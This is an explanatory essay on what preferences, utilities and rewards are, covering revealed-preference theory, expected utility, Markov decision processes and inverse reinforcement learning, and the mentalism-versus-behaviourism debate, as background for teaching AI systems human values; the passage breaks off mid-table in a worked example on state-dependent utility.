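# What a preference is, how it can be inferred from behaviour, and what this means for teaching AI systems human values

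## What do "preference", "utility" and "reward" mean?

A preference is a comparative evaluation. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, for example, ranks tea above coffee. Economists use preferences to explain and predict what people buy. Philosophers ask which preferences a rational person could have, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) try to infer people's preferences from their behaviour so that machines can act on them. This inference is difficult even for ordinary acts.

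A woman leaves home on a grey morning without her umbrella. Perhaps she has a preference: she hates carrying it and would rather risk getting wet. Perhaps she has a false belief that the day will be dry because she misread the forecast. She may have a bias, giving too much weight to the last three grey mornings, which stayed dry. Or she may have made a slip, meaning to take the umbrella but forgetting it. A neighbour across the street sees the same thing in all four cases, so the neighbour can't tell whether she would want someone to run after her with the umbrella. A machine that learns what people want by watching them has the same problem. How much can an observer infer about what people want from what they do, and what must the observer assume to do so?

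### The preference relation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations of the form "A prefers X to Y". Evaluations concern value, so thinking that rain is likely is not a preference. They are subjective because they belong to an agent, either a person or a group, which excludes impersonal claims such as "umbrellas are better than raincoats". They are also comparative, so wanting something is not enough unless the agent prefers it to something else. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether a preference is a state of mind or only a pattern in choices, but both sides use the same formal tools.

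What the agent is ranking also matters. Economists usually speak of preferences over bundles of goods, but whether someone prefers wood to bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. An observer who sees her take the wood learns little until he knows what she wants it for.

The basic relation is weak preference, written X ≽ Y, which means the agent finds X at least as good as Y. The other notions build on it.

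| Term | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict preference, X ≻ Y | X ≽ Y, but not Y ≽ X | Ana would rather have tea than coffee. |
| Indifference, X ∼ Y | X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X | Ana finds an apple and a banana equally good. |
| Completeness | For any two options, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X | Ana can rank any two dishes on the menu, ties allowed. |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | Ana likes soup at least as much as salad and salad at least as much as pie, so she likes soup at least as much as pie. |

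Strict preference and indifference are definitions, while completeness and transitivity are axioms, or assumptions about how an agent's preferences relate to one another. Real people violate both axioms.

Completeness fails when a person has no view on how two options compare. Many people could not say, for example, whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Having no view is different from being indifferent. Someone indifferent between an apple and a banana will take the apple if it comes with a small coin, but a small coin would hardly help anyone decide between the pyramids and the panda. Sometimes a person forms a view on reflection, and sometimes they could arrive at any of several views, or at none. Behaviour tends to hide this, because a person who has to choose will choose something, and the choice looks like a ranking to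 an observer.

The best-known problem for transitivity comes from differences too small to notice. Suppose there are 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later cup with one more grain than the cup before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker is indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she plainly is not.

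The usual defence of transitivity as a standard of rationality is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap for a stamp she prefers. She enters the shop with A, pays to exchange it for C, pays again to exchange C for B, and pays a third time to get A back. She now has the stamp she came with and 30 cents less, and the dealer can start again. The argument assumes that after every swap she would still pay some sum for the next one. It shows that cyclic preferences are costly, but not whether actual people have them.

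### From an order to a number

A utility function assigns a number to each option so that the numbers reproduce the agent's ordering: u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when X ≽ Y. Bentham and Mill had earlier used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, and economists once held that people choose whatever brings them more pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should use only the order of people's preferences. Modern decision theory therefore starts with preferences and uses the numbers to describe them, so saying that an option had more utility doesn't explain why the agent chose it.

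According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a utility function exists for a finite set of options exactly when the preference ordering is complete and transitive. The collector's cycle shows why transitivity is necessary, since A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A. If the ordering is complete and transitive, we can construct a utility function by giving each option a score equal to the number of options it is at least as good as. The scores then fall into the same order as the preferences.

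These numbers are ordinal, meaning that only their order matters. If someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, then 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 100, 2 and 1. The 100 does not mean that she likes Cardiff especially strongly. For the same reason, averages of ordinal utilities are meaningless. A coin toss between options with utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, and a toss between options with utilities 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second toss now ranks higher.

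### Expected utility

Most choices are a little like those coin tosses, because the chooser does not know how things will turn out. Expected utility theory tells her to weight the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, given the act, and add up:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works the sum for an umbrella. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6.

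| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

Taking the umbrella scores higher. If the utilities are instead 2 for wet, 4 for encumbered and 8 for free, the ranking of the three outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the agent should leave it. The theory therefore requires a measure of how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another, as well as a ranking. We can't tell from her choice alone whether the woman who left her umbrella behind has the second set of utilities, or has the first set and puts the chance of rain at 0.4, which makes leaving it worth 6 and taking it worth 5.

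Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure strength of preference from choices between lotteries. Suppose we assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If the traveller is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok has utility 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature. Had we assigned Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have been 4. Utilities of this kind are called cardinal. Any two functions that represent the same preferences differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant, so we can meaningfully compare the sizes of the gaps between one person's utilities. We still can't compare utilities between people, because two travellers with identical preferences over every lottery may differ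 in how much they like the options. One may love Cardiff while the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives.

The procedure assumes that the traveller judges lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that her preferences fit this description if and only if they satisfy completeness, transitivity and two further axioms, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if X ≽ Y ≽ Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. People resist this when Z is death and X is only ten dollars better than Y, but the same people would accept the small risk of being killed while crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence requires that mixing the same third option into two others doesn't change which one is preferred. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should prefer "apple on heads, chocolate on tails" to "banana on heads,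 chocolate on tails", whatever the odds of heads.

People regularly violate independence, though it looks harmless. In a problem due to the economist Maurice Allais, the first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a draw from 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. The second choice is between a draw in which 34 of the 100 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 pay $2,500. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first case and the chance of $2,500 in the second. But the second choice is the first with the prize on the same 66 tickets cut from $2,400 to nothing in both options. If the utility of nothing is set at 0, the first choice implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) exceeds 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second implies the reverse. No utility function fits both, so an observer who assumes that these people maximise expected utility cannot explain their choices.

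### Rewards over time

The umbrella is a single decision. For decisions that set up later decisions, economists and computer scientists use the Markov decision process (MDP). Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set it out in their textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* has the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. An MDP has five parts:

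- **States.** The robot's battery is high or low. A state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future.
- **Actions.** The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go and recharge.
- **Transition probabilities**, p(s′ | s, a): the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. A search may drain the battery.
- **A reward function**, r(s, a): the payoff that action a in state s brings at once, on average, leaving aside whatever it leads to later. A can earns +1, and a flat battery, which means that someone has to rescue the robot, costs 3.
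- **A discount factor**, γ, between 0 and 1: how much a reward keeps of its worth for each step of delay.

A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. It describes what the agent does, not why. The agent aims to find a policy that maximises the expected value of the return, which is the discounted sum R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … of future rewards. If γ = 0, only the next reward counts. If γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

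Two robots with the same reward function can behave differently if their discount factors differ, as an example with invented numbers shows. A search brings in two cans, and waiting brings in 0.2 cans on average. A low battery lasts through a search seven times in ten, and a high battery is still high after a search nine times in ten. On a low battery, a robot with γ = 0 searches, because its expected reward is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 for searching, 0.2 for waiting and 0 for recharging. A robot with γ = 0.9 should recharge, because its expected return is about 16.5 for recharging and 15.9 for searching.

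Reward plays the same role in an MDP as utility does in economics, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) calls r(s, a) "the reward or utility function". Strictly, the counterpart of an outcome's utility is the return, which adds up the rewards over a whole course of events. An engineer who trains a robot writes its reward function, whereas a reward function for a person is an observer's hypothesis about what that person cares about.

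Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of some reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) proved exactly what this requires. The agent's preferences over possible histories must satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern and a fifth about time: when the same step is added to the start of two histories, the preference between them must stay the same, except that its strength is multiplied by the discount factor for that step. Utility then satisfies u(step, then history) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(history). The discount factor may vary from step to step.

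A diner who prefers fish to meat, but not two days running, violates the fifth axiom, because adding fish today to the start of both histories reverses her preference about tomorrow. The modeller can repair this by making yesterday's dinner part of today's state. Other failures are harder to repair. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to give up incomparable goals, so the person with no view about the pyramids and the panda has no reward function.

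### Why infer preferences instead of writing them down?

An agent that maximises reward will pursue whatever its reward function favours, and people are poor at writing down what they want. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when this loses the game. Chess at least has a clear result to reward. Rawat and Rust mention cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, which most adults can do but for which nobody has an obvious formula. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that it is hard to state how a driver should trade one aim off against another but easy to watch someone who drives well. There is also plenty of behaviour to learn from. Researchers working on Google Maps fitted a model of route preferences to 110 million trips, in which travellers had traded traffic and distance against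 hills, safety and scenery. Rawat and Rust report that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. According to *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell argued in 2000 for doing this instead of copying the behaviour because the reward is the most succinct and transferable description of a task. If the council closes a bridge on a commuter's route, for example, a record of her turns is no longer useful, but her dislike of hills still applies. Inverse reinforcement learning is part of a wider project to have machines learn what people value instead of giving them a fixed objective. Nate Soares named this the value learning problem, and *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based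 and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the term.

Methods for inferring preferences from behaviour usually assume that the person already acts more or less optimally. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries a range of film genres before she discovers that she enjoys thrillers most. Her early choices are experiments, and a recommendation system that treats them as settled tastes will keep recommending the wrong films.

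## Is a preference a state of mind or a pattern of choice?

A viewer who is still trying out film genres will pick some films that she turns out not to like. Describing her this way separates her likes from her choices, which many economists have refused to do. On their view, which philosophers call behaviourism, saying that someone prefers thrillers to comedies only describes a pattern in what she picks. According to the opposing view, mentalism, a preference is a state of mind that helps cause her choices.

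### Samuelson's axiom

Behaviourism in economics goes back to an article that Paul Samuelson published in 1938. Where Pareto had kept only the order of people's preferences, Samuelson wanted to do without the preferences as well. Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, quotes his aim of "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Samuelson started from what shoppers buy, and he needed only one restriction on it, which economists now call the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. Leaving ties aside, it runs:

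> If someone chooses X when Y is available, she never chooses Y when X is available.

In an invented example, basket A holds four loaves and three cheeses, and basket B holds six loaves and one cheese. When a loaf costs £1 and a cheese £2, A costs £10 and B costs £8. A shopper who buys A could have afforded B, so she has revealed a preference for A. The next week a loaf costs £2 and a cheese £1. If she now buys B for £13, she breaks the axiom, because A would have cost her only £11. But if a loaf still cost £1 and a cheese had risen to £4, A would cost £16, and with £10 to spend she could buy B without inconsistency.

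An observer can build a whole preference ordering out of choices that satisfy the axiom. Suppose he watches a diner choose from every possible menu of a few dishes, and counts her as preferring one dish to another if she picks it when the menu has only those two. She has to pick something from each pair, so the relation is complete. To see that it is also transitive, suppose she picks soup over salad and salad over pie. When all three are on the menu, she can't pick salad, because she has chosen soup over it, or pie, because she has chosen salad over it. So she picks soup. Since she has now chosen soup with pie available, the axiom rules out choosing pie when soup is available, so she picks soup from that pair too. The same reasoning shows that on any longer menu she picks the dish she prefers to each of the others.

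Real shoppers don't choose from every possible menu. With three or more goods, someone's purchases can form a circle (A over B, B over C and C over A) without any two of them violating the Weak Axiom. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker introduced a stronger axiom that forbids such circles, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite record of purchases. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), Samuelson's programme was meant to get rid of utility but eventually gave economists the tools to derive utility functions from choices. Economists now fit such a function to observed choices and use it to predict other choices.

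Scholars disagree about whether Samuelson was a behaviourist. Guala cites historians who think he never was, and notes that the phrase "revealed preference" does not appear in the 1938 article. Samuelson introduced it ten years later. The phrase is an odd one for a behaviourist to use, because it suggests that a preference is something separate from the choice that reveals it.

### Economics without minds

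An economist who relies on revealed preferences may mean only that choices are her evidence for preferences, or she may mean that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) point out that the first claim doesn't imply the second, and that only the second is behaviourist.

In their 2008 paper "The Case for Mindless Economics", Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that economists should test theories only against people's choices, and that two theories which imply the same choices are really one theory. They added that a theory should ideally represent people as maximising something. An economist can accept all this without denying that people have minds. Beck observes that an economist can tell a waiter she prefers red wine to white and mean it in the ordinary sense, as long as she remembers that "prefer"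 has a different, technical sense in her work.

Defining preferences as patterns of choice has some advantages for economists. They mostly observe choices, and under this definition they don't have to infer a state of mind from them, which they could get wrong. They also don't have to wait for psychologists to agree about how people make decisions, and they can apply the same theory to anyone who chooses consistently, however that person decides.

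Dietrich and List answer with examples from other sciences. Archaeologists use the pots they dig up to support theories about how people lived. Most people accept that electrons exist, although all anyone sees is the trail of condensed vapour an electron leaves in a cloud chamber. What scientists can observe also expands, as it did with the microscope, so there is no good reason to fix permanently what counts as evidence in economics. Whether people maximise anything is also a question for research. Herbert Simon thought they often settle for an option that is good enough.

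These comparisons show that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it, but they don't show that this is true of economic theory. To show that, we need a case in which we know all of a person's choices and still don't know something about their preferences.

### The last apple and the cocaine

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, published the best-known cases of this kind in 1993. In a common version of the first, a host passes a guest a fruit bowl that holds a single apple. She takes nothing, because taking the last piece of fruit would be rude. If the bowl had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple.

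In the second case, an acquaintance invites a man in for tea. He stays if the choice is between tea and going home, but he goes home if the host also offers cocaine.

| What is available | What the person chooses | Preference revealed |
|---|---|---|
| apple, nothing | nothing | nothing ≻ apple |
| apple, orange, nothing | apple | apple ≻ nothing |
| tea, going home | tea | tea ≻ going home |
| tea, cocaine, going home | going home | going home ≻ tea |

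Each pair of choices breaks the Weak Axiom, so no single ordering of the options fits both choices in a pair. But neither person is confused. The guest would like an apple but doesn't want to be greedy, and whether taking the apple is greedy depends on whether there is also an orange. The visitor doesn't want cocaine, but he learns something about his host from the offer, and that affects how he feels about the tea.

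Dietrich and List discuss another version, in which the guest likes large apples better than small ones. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, she politely takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, she takes the small one. They think, plausibly, that calling her irrational would be a bad explanation. Sen concluded more generally that an observer can't tell whether choices are consistent from the choices alone, and has to know something about what the person is trying to do.

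### Redescribing the options

The usual reply is that the observer has described the options wrongly. When the guest could take an apple, it was the last piece of fruit in the first case, but in the second she would leave an orange for someone else, so these were different options. Likewise, tea with an acquaintance is a different option from tea with an acquaintance who keeps cocaine in the house. Once the table lists four options instead of two, the contradictions disappear.

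This is sensible, but it is hard to say where it should stop. The stamp collector from earlier prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If we label each stamp with the alternative that was beside it, she has chosen A-when-B-was-there over B-when-A-was-there, and likewise for the other two pairs. There are now six options instead of three, and a consistent ordering ranks the three she chose above the three she rejected. We can relabel any record of choices this way. The axiom then excludes nothing, because no option appears on two menus. It also predicts nothing, because the next menu will contain only options that nobody has seen her choose or reject.

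So the defender of the axiom must say which differences between options count. The obvious answer is that a difference counts if it matters to the person. It matters to the guest whether she is taking the last piece of fruit, but presumably not whether the bowl is blue. This answer relies on what matters to people, which the behaviourist hoped to leave out of an account of preference.

### Preferences as total evaluations

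Mentalists avoid this problem, but they must explain which state of mind a preference is. The philosopher Daniel Hausman gave an answer in a 2012 book, and *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman, 2023) defends it against later critics. On his account, a preference is a ranking of options that influences what someone chooses. The ranking is subjective because it ranks the options as the person understands them. Most importantly, it is total, meaning that it takes in everything the person finds relevant to the choice. If Jill ranks some options only by how much she would enjoy them, or only by how much good they would do her uncle, her ranking is partial.

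Hausman bases this account on how economists use preferences. They assume that Jill's preferences determine what she does, given her beliefs and the options open to her. That assumption would fail if her scruples or manners could affect her choice independently of her preferences, so her ranking must already take them into account. The polite guest therefore doesn't act against her preferences. She ranks the apple first by taste alone, but all things considered she would rather leave it. A total ranking need not be wise or careful, and parts of it may rest on a whim.

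Hausman admits that nobody has the complete and transitive ranking found in economists' models. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on how much he had for dinner, whether he is on a diet and how likely the second scoop is to drip on his suit. To get a ranking that never shifts with the circumstances, we would have to describe the options as complete states of the world. So the mentalist redescribes options too, but he can justify stopping once the descriptions include what Jack cares about in the case at hand.

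Sen would use the word "preference" more narrowly. In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", he complained that economists use a single ranking to represent both a person's choices and her interests. He distinguished sympathy from commitment. If knowing that a government tortures prisoners makes someone ill, and she campaigns to stop it, she acts from sympathy, and success will make her feel better. If knowing about it leaves her no worse off, but she campaigns because she thinks torture is wrong, she acts from commitment. People who act from commitment may choose an option they expect to be worse for them than another available one.

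One of the essay's examples is a joke about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains that this is unfair, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the smaller one, and the second asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he has. On a simple behaviourist view, the second boy is right, because the first would have chosen the small apple and therefore prefers it. But the first boy's anger suggests that he would have taken it out of fairness and not because he wanted it.

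Hausman counts the first boy's sense of fairness as part of his total ranking. He agrees with Sen that preferring something is different from being better off with it. In his example, Abigail prefers that the Republicans win back the Senate, while rightly believing that the result won't affect her own interests. But on his account, nobody who knows what is available ever chooses against her preferences. The drawback is that "She chose it because she preferred it" becomes nearly true by definition. Hausman answers that the explanation gains content from the link between preferences over actions and preferences over their consequences. For example, we explain someone's vote by what she wants the winner to do.

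The same example is a problem for the behaviourist, because no single voter chooses who wins. People have preferences about many things they never get to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the outcomes of a lottery. Someone can choose to buy a ticket but can't choose to win, even though she prefers winning. In a game between two players, the first player's move often depends on how she ranks outcomes that only the second player can bring about. If preferences were choices, she would have no such ranking, and nobody could specify the game.

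A behaviourist can reply that a preference is what someone would choose if she could. Hausman thinks a behaviourist who says this has conceded that preferences are mental states. He has never chosen between bran flakes and toast with marmalade, so a claim about what he would choose is a prediction. To make it, an observer has to assume that he already has a disposition to take the toast if he came to believe that both were available. Hausman argues that a disposition that depends on his beliefs is a mental state.

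### Theoretical entities and dispositions

Dietrich and List are mentalists too, but they claim less about the mind than Hausman does. They argue that nearly every theory of economic decision-making contains a relation or function that plays the role of a preference. Scientists in other fields provisionally accept as real whatever their best theories can't do without. For example, the standard theory of particle physics required the Higgs boson before anyone had detected one. If economics is a normal science, economists should treat preferences the same way, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories. And since a preference's role is to move an agent to act, whatever plays that role is very likely a mental state. This approach, which philosophers call functionalism, identifies a mental state by what it does, without requiring anyone to say what it is made of or where in the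 brain to find it.

The argument is only as good as the theories it relies on, and there are reasons to doubt some of them. For example, choices like those in Allais's problem count against expected utility theory. But the psychological theories that economists have proposed in its place also include preferences, so Dietrich and List's argument doesn't depend on any particular theory. An economist who regards all such theories as just forecasting tools will be harder to persuade.

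When a diner's choices satisfy the Weak Axiom on every menu, exactly one ordering fits them, and it makes little practical difference whether we call it a description of her choices or of her mind. It does matter for the polite guest, because several explanations can fit everything she does at the table. She may have complicated preferences over apples in particular company, she may be following a rule of politeness, or she may want her host to think well of her. If Gul and Pesendorfer are right, these are one theory in different words. Dietrich and List reply that she would explain herself differently in each case, if she answered honestly, and that in situations nobody has observed yet, her choices may depend on which explanation is true. A guest who only wants her host's good opinion might well take the last apple when he leaves the room. Dietrich and List recommend that economists look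 for such situations and use what people say about their reasons.

Guala rejects both sides and argues that a preference is a disposition, like the solubility of salt or the fragility of a vase. When we call a vase fragile, we mean that it will break if someone drops it, and we can know that without knowing anything about the structure of glass. Unlike fragility, preferences depend on beliefs, which is why behaviourism fails. But the same disposition can have different causes. A man called Tony once fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time he felt nauseous, the second time he remembered the illness and decided against it, and by the third time refusing had become a habit. We can correctly say on all three occasions that he prefers not to eat it.

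In other cases the cause isn't psychological at all. Guala compares a car buyer with a university committee.

| | Car buyer | Hiring committee |
|---|---|---|
| Options | cars X, Y and Z | Smith, Jones and Brown |
| Rankings | comfort: X, Y, Z; speed: Z, X, Y; price: Y, Z, X | member 1: Smith, Jones, Brown; member 2: Brown, Smith, Jones; member 3: Jones, Brown, Smith |
| Rule | take the car that is better on most counts | take the candidate with most votes |
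| Result | X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X | Smith over Jones, Jones over Brown, Brown over Smith |

The car buyer and the university committee both end up with cyclic preferences. The buyer uses a short cut to save effort, and presenting the cars to her differently might help. The committee's preferences are cyclic because the university makes it vote on two candidates at a time, so the remedy is to change the rules. Biologists also ascribe preferences to hermit crabs, which are slower to abandon a good shell than a poor one when an experimenter gives them electric shocks. Guala's slogan is "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans", although whether machines have preferences of their own is a large, separate question.

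A functionalist could accept nearly all of this and still call the committee's disposition a mental state of the committee. Guala thinks little would follow from this, because no single science is likely to explain the preferences of people, committees and crabs. To that extent, the disagreement is about the word "mental". Hausman finds Guala's argument compelling and now limits his own account to human preferences.

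### Thoma's defence of revealed preference

Johanna Thoma defends a weaker version of the behaviourist view in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020). She concedes that economists must consider people's beliefs when describing the options, and calls this a limited mentalism. On her account, a preference is still a pattern in what a person does or would choose among those options, and economists need not say what moves the person to choose.

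Her other argument is that mentalists have no suitable state of mind to identify with a preference. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* challenges the view, held by most philosophers, that economists are refining everyday talk of beliefs and desires. Thoma's example is a woman who drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both choices into one ordering, an economist needs options such as "tea before an important meeting". But what the woman desires is a nice taste and to stay calm. On the first morning she probably just thought she would like some coffee, and didn't rank coffee on quiet days against tea on busy ones.

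Beck replies that a preference could be the whole mechanism that leads the woman to coffee on one morning and tea on another, and doesn't have to be a conscious thought. Hausman adds that choices are no more finely divided than desires. Observers only see her choose coffee on one day and tea on another, and someone who has worked out how meetings affect her choice will still be surprised when she has tea for a sore throat.

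Redescription is the harder problem for Thoma. She proposes that an option's description should match what the chooser believes about it, and should include any feature that would change the choice if the chooser believed it to be present or absent. Beck objects that these are exactly the features the chooser's preferences respond to, so an economist who looks for them is really gathering information about those preferences. If we apply the rule literally, it also seems to allow the stamp collector's labels again, since what she picks does depend on which other stamp is on the counter. An economist who only wants to forecast can perhaps accept that, provided few such features matter in practice.

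Another, older objection is that if a preference for the vegetarian dish is just the choice of it, the preference can't explain the choice, because nothing can cause itself. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation need not name a cause. On a unificationist view, we explain things by bringing many of them under a few patterns, and a utility function does that for a person's choices. This is a fair answer if we want to summarise behaviour, but causes are more useful for predicting how a person will act when her circumstances change.

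### Can an observer be wrong about someone's preferences?

Beck imagines someone who watches Thoma's coffee drinker only on days when she has no important meeting. She chooses coffee every time, and the observer concludes that she always prefers it to tea.

If her preferences are only the pattern in the choices she has made so far, he is right. He could be wrong only if he had misreported what she took or what else she could have had. It would make no sense to ask whether she really wanted the coffee. Few people now defend such a strict view. On Thoma's view, he is mistaken, because the woman would choose tea before a meeting. But if he knew every choice she would make, among the options as she sees them, he could not be wrong about her preferences.

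Guala's observer can be right about a woman's preference and wrong about what causes it. He may attribute her choice of coffee to taste when it comes from habit, and he will probably discover this only when something breaks the habit. For Dietrich and List, he can then be wrong about her preferences themselves, even if the error never shows in her choices. On their view, two accounts of the polite guest may match on everything she would do at the table, and one of them can still be false.

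Hausman's account leaves an observer the most room for error. A person's ranking covers things she may never make a choice about, such as elections, lotteries and other people's moves. The choices she does make are evidence of her ranking only to an observer who knows what she believes. Someone who got the whole ranking right could still be wrong about what would be good for her, because the ranking includes everything that moves her and, as Sen's campaigner shows, people sometimes act for reasons other than their own benefit.

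## Can choices show what a person wants without showing what they believe?

At the end of Shakespeare's *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo finds Juliet in her family's tomb, takes her for dead and poisons himself. She has only drunk a potion that imitates death, and they could still have eloped. Hausman used the scene in his 2012 book, and *Taking Preferences Seriously*, Decancq's review of the book, quotes the passage. If a preference is whatever someone chooses from the options he really has, Romeo prefers death to a life with Juliet. But he kills himself because he can't bear to live without her, so an observer who doesn't know what he believes will get his preference backwards.

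In a more everyday example from Guala, Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, while Tony would rather have gone to Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly thinks it is closed. Thoma would count only the restaurants Tony believes are open as his options, so that his choice no longer conflicts with his preference. Hausman replies that, described this way, the two men have made different choices even though they went to the same restaurant, and nobody could discover this by watching them. He adds that we can't infer beliefs without knowing desires either. Even if Amy says "I believe it", we can infer that she does only by assuming that she wants to tell the truth.

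Decancq wonders how much this matters to working economists, who mostly study situations in which beliefs stay fixed. It probably matters little when a shopper can see the bread and the price, but it matters a lot under uncertainty, as in the umbrella example. One might hope that an observer who saw enough choices could work out the beliefs and the preferences together.

### Measuring beliefs and desires together

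Frank Ramsey showed how to do this in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". The lotteries in the first section had stated chances, such as 1/4 for Amsterdam and 3/4 for Cardiff. Ramsey also wanted to measure how likely the traveller thought each outcome was, and he did it in three steps.

1. **Find an event that she thinks is as likely as not.** Suppose she prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, but is indifferent between "Cardiff on heads, Amsterdam on tails" and "Amsterdam on heads, Cardiff on tails". If she thought heads more likely, she would want Cardiff on heads. So her probability for heads is 1/2.
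2. **Use the coin to measure her utilities.** This works as before, with coin tosses in place of stated chances. If Dublin is exactly as good to her as a toss between Amsterdam (0) and Cardiff (1), it is worth 1/2, and if Bangkok is as good as a toss between Dublin and Cardiff, it is worth 3/4. Further tosses can divide the scale as finely as the observer likes.
3. **Use the utilities to measure her other beliefs.** Offer her Cardiff if her train is on time tonight and Amsterdam if it is late. If she finds this exactly as good as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok, her probability that the train will be on time is 3/4.

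In general, if B for certain is exactly as good to her as "A if E happens, C if it doesn't", then

P(E) = (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)).

Leonard Savage, a statistician, took the steps in the opposite order in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He treated an act as a rule that gives an outcome for each possible state of the world, as taking an umbrella has one outcome if it rains and another if it stays dry. Someone who would rather have £10 if it rains than £10 if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely. An observer can then offer her choices between bets on rain and bets on the results of more and more coin tosses, until he has narrowed her probability of rain down to a single number. Once he has her probabilities, every act is a lottery with known chances, and he can measure her utilities as von Neumann and Morgenstern did.

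Savage proved that if someone's preferences over all such acts satisfy his axioms, exactly one set of probabilities and one cardinal utility function represent them. This holds only if each outcome has the same utility in every state. She must value £10 as much in the rain as in the dry, or her preference for one bet over another could reflect the value of the prize instead of the chance of winning it. Two of Savage's axioms express part of this idea by requiring that she rank any two outcomes the same way in every state, and that the event she would rather bet on not depend on the prize.

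Ramsey must similarly assume that the traveller doesn't care how his coin lands, apart from what she gets as a result. She can't choose how the coin lands, so none of her actual choices will show whether she cares.

### What goes wrong when value depends on the state

Suppose the woman who left her umbrella at home put the chance of rain at 0.25. If it rains, having the umbrella is worth 8 to her and not having it is worth 0. If it stays dry, having it is worth 6 and not having it is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 6 = 6.5, and leaving it has 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, so she leaves it.

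Now let the observer pick any positive number f(s) for each state s. He multiplies the probability of the state by f(s) and divides every utility in that state by f(s). The probabilities may no longer add up to 1, so he divides them all by their total, Z = Σ P(s)f(s). For an act whose utility in state s is u(s), the new expected utility is

EU′(act) = Σ [P(s)f(s)/Z] × [u(s)/f(s)] = (1/Z) Σ P(s)u(s) = EU(act)/Z.

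The two factors cancel, leaving the expected utility of every act divided by the same positive number. This doesn't change the order of the acts, so the woman would make all the same choices as before. The table shows this for three values of f in the rain, with f = 1 in the dry.

| f for rain | Chance of rain | Utilities in rain (take, leave) | Utilities in the dry (take, leave) | Expected utility (take, leave) |
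|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 8, 0 | 6, 10 | 6.5, 7.5 |
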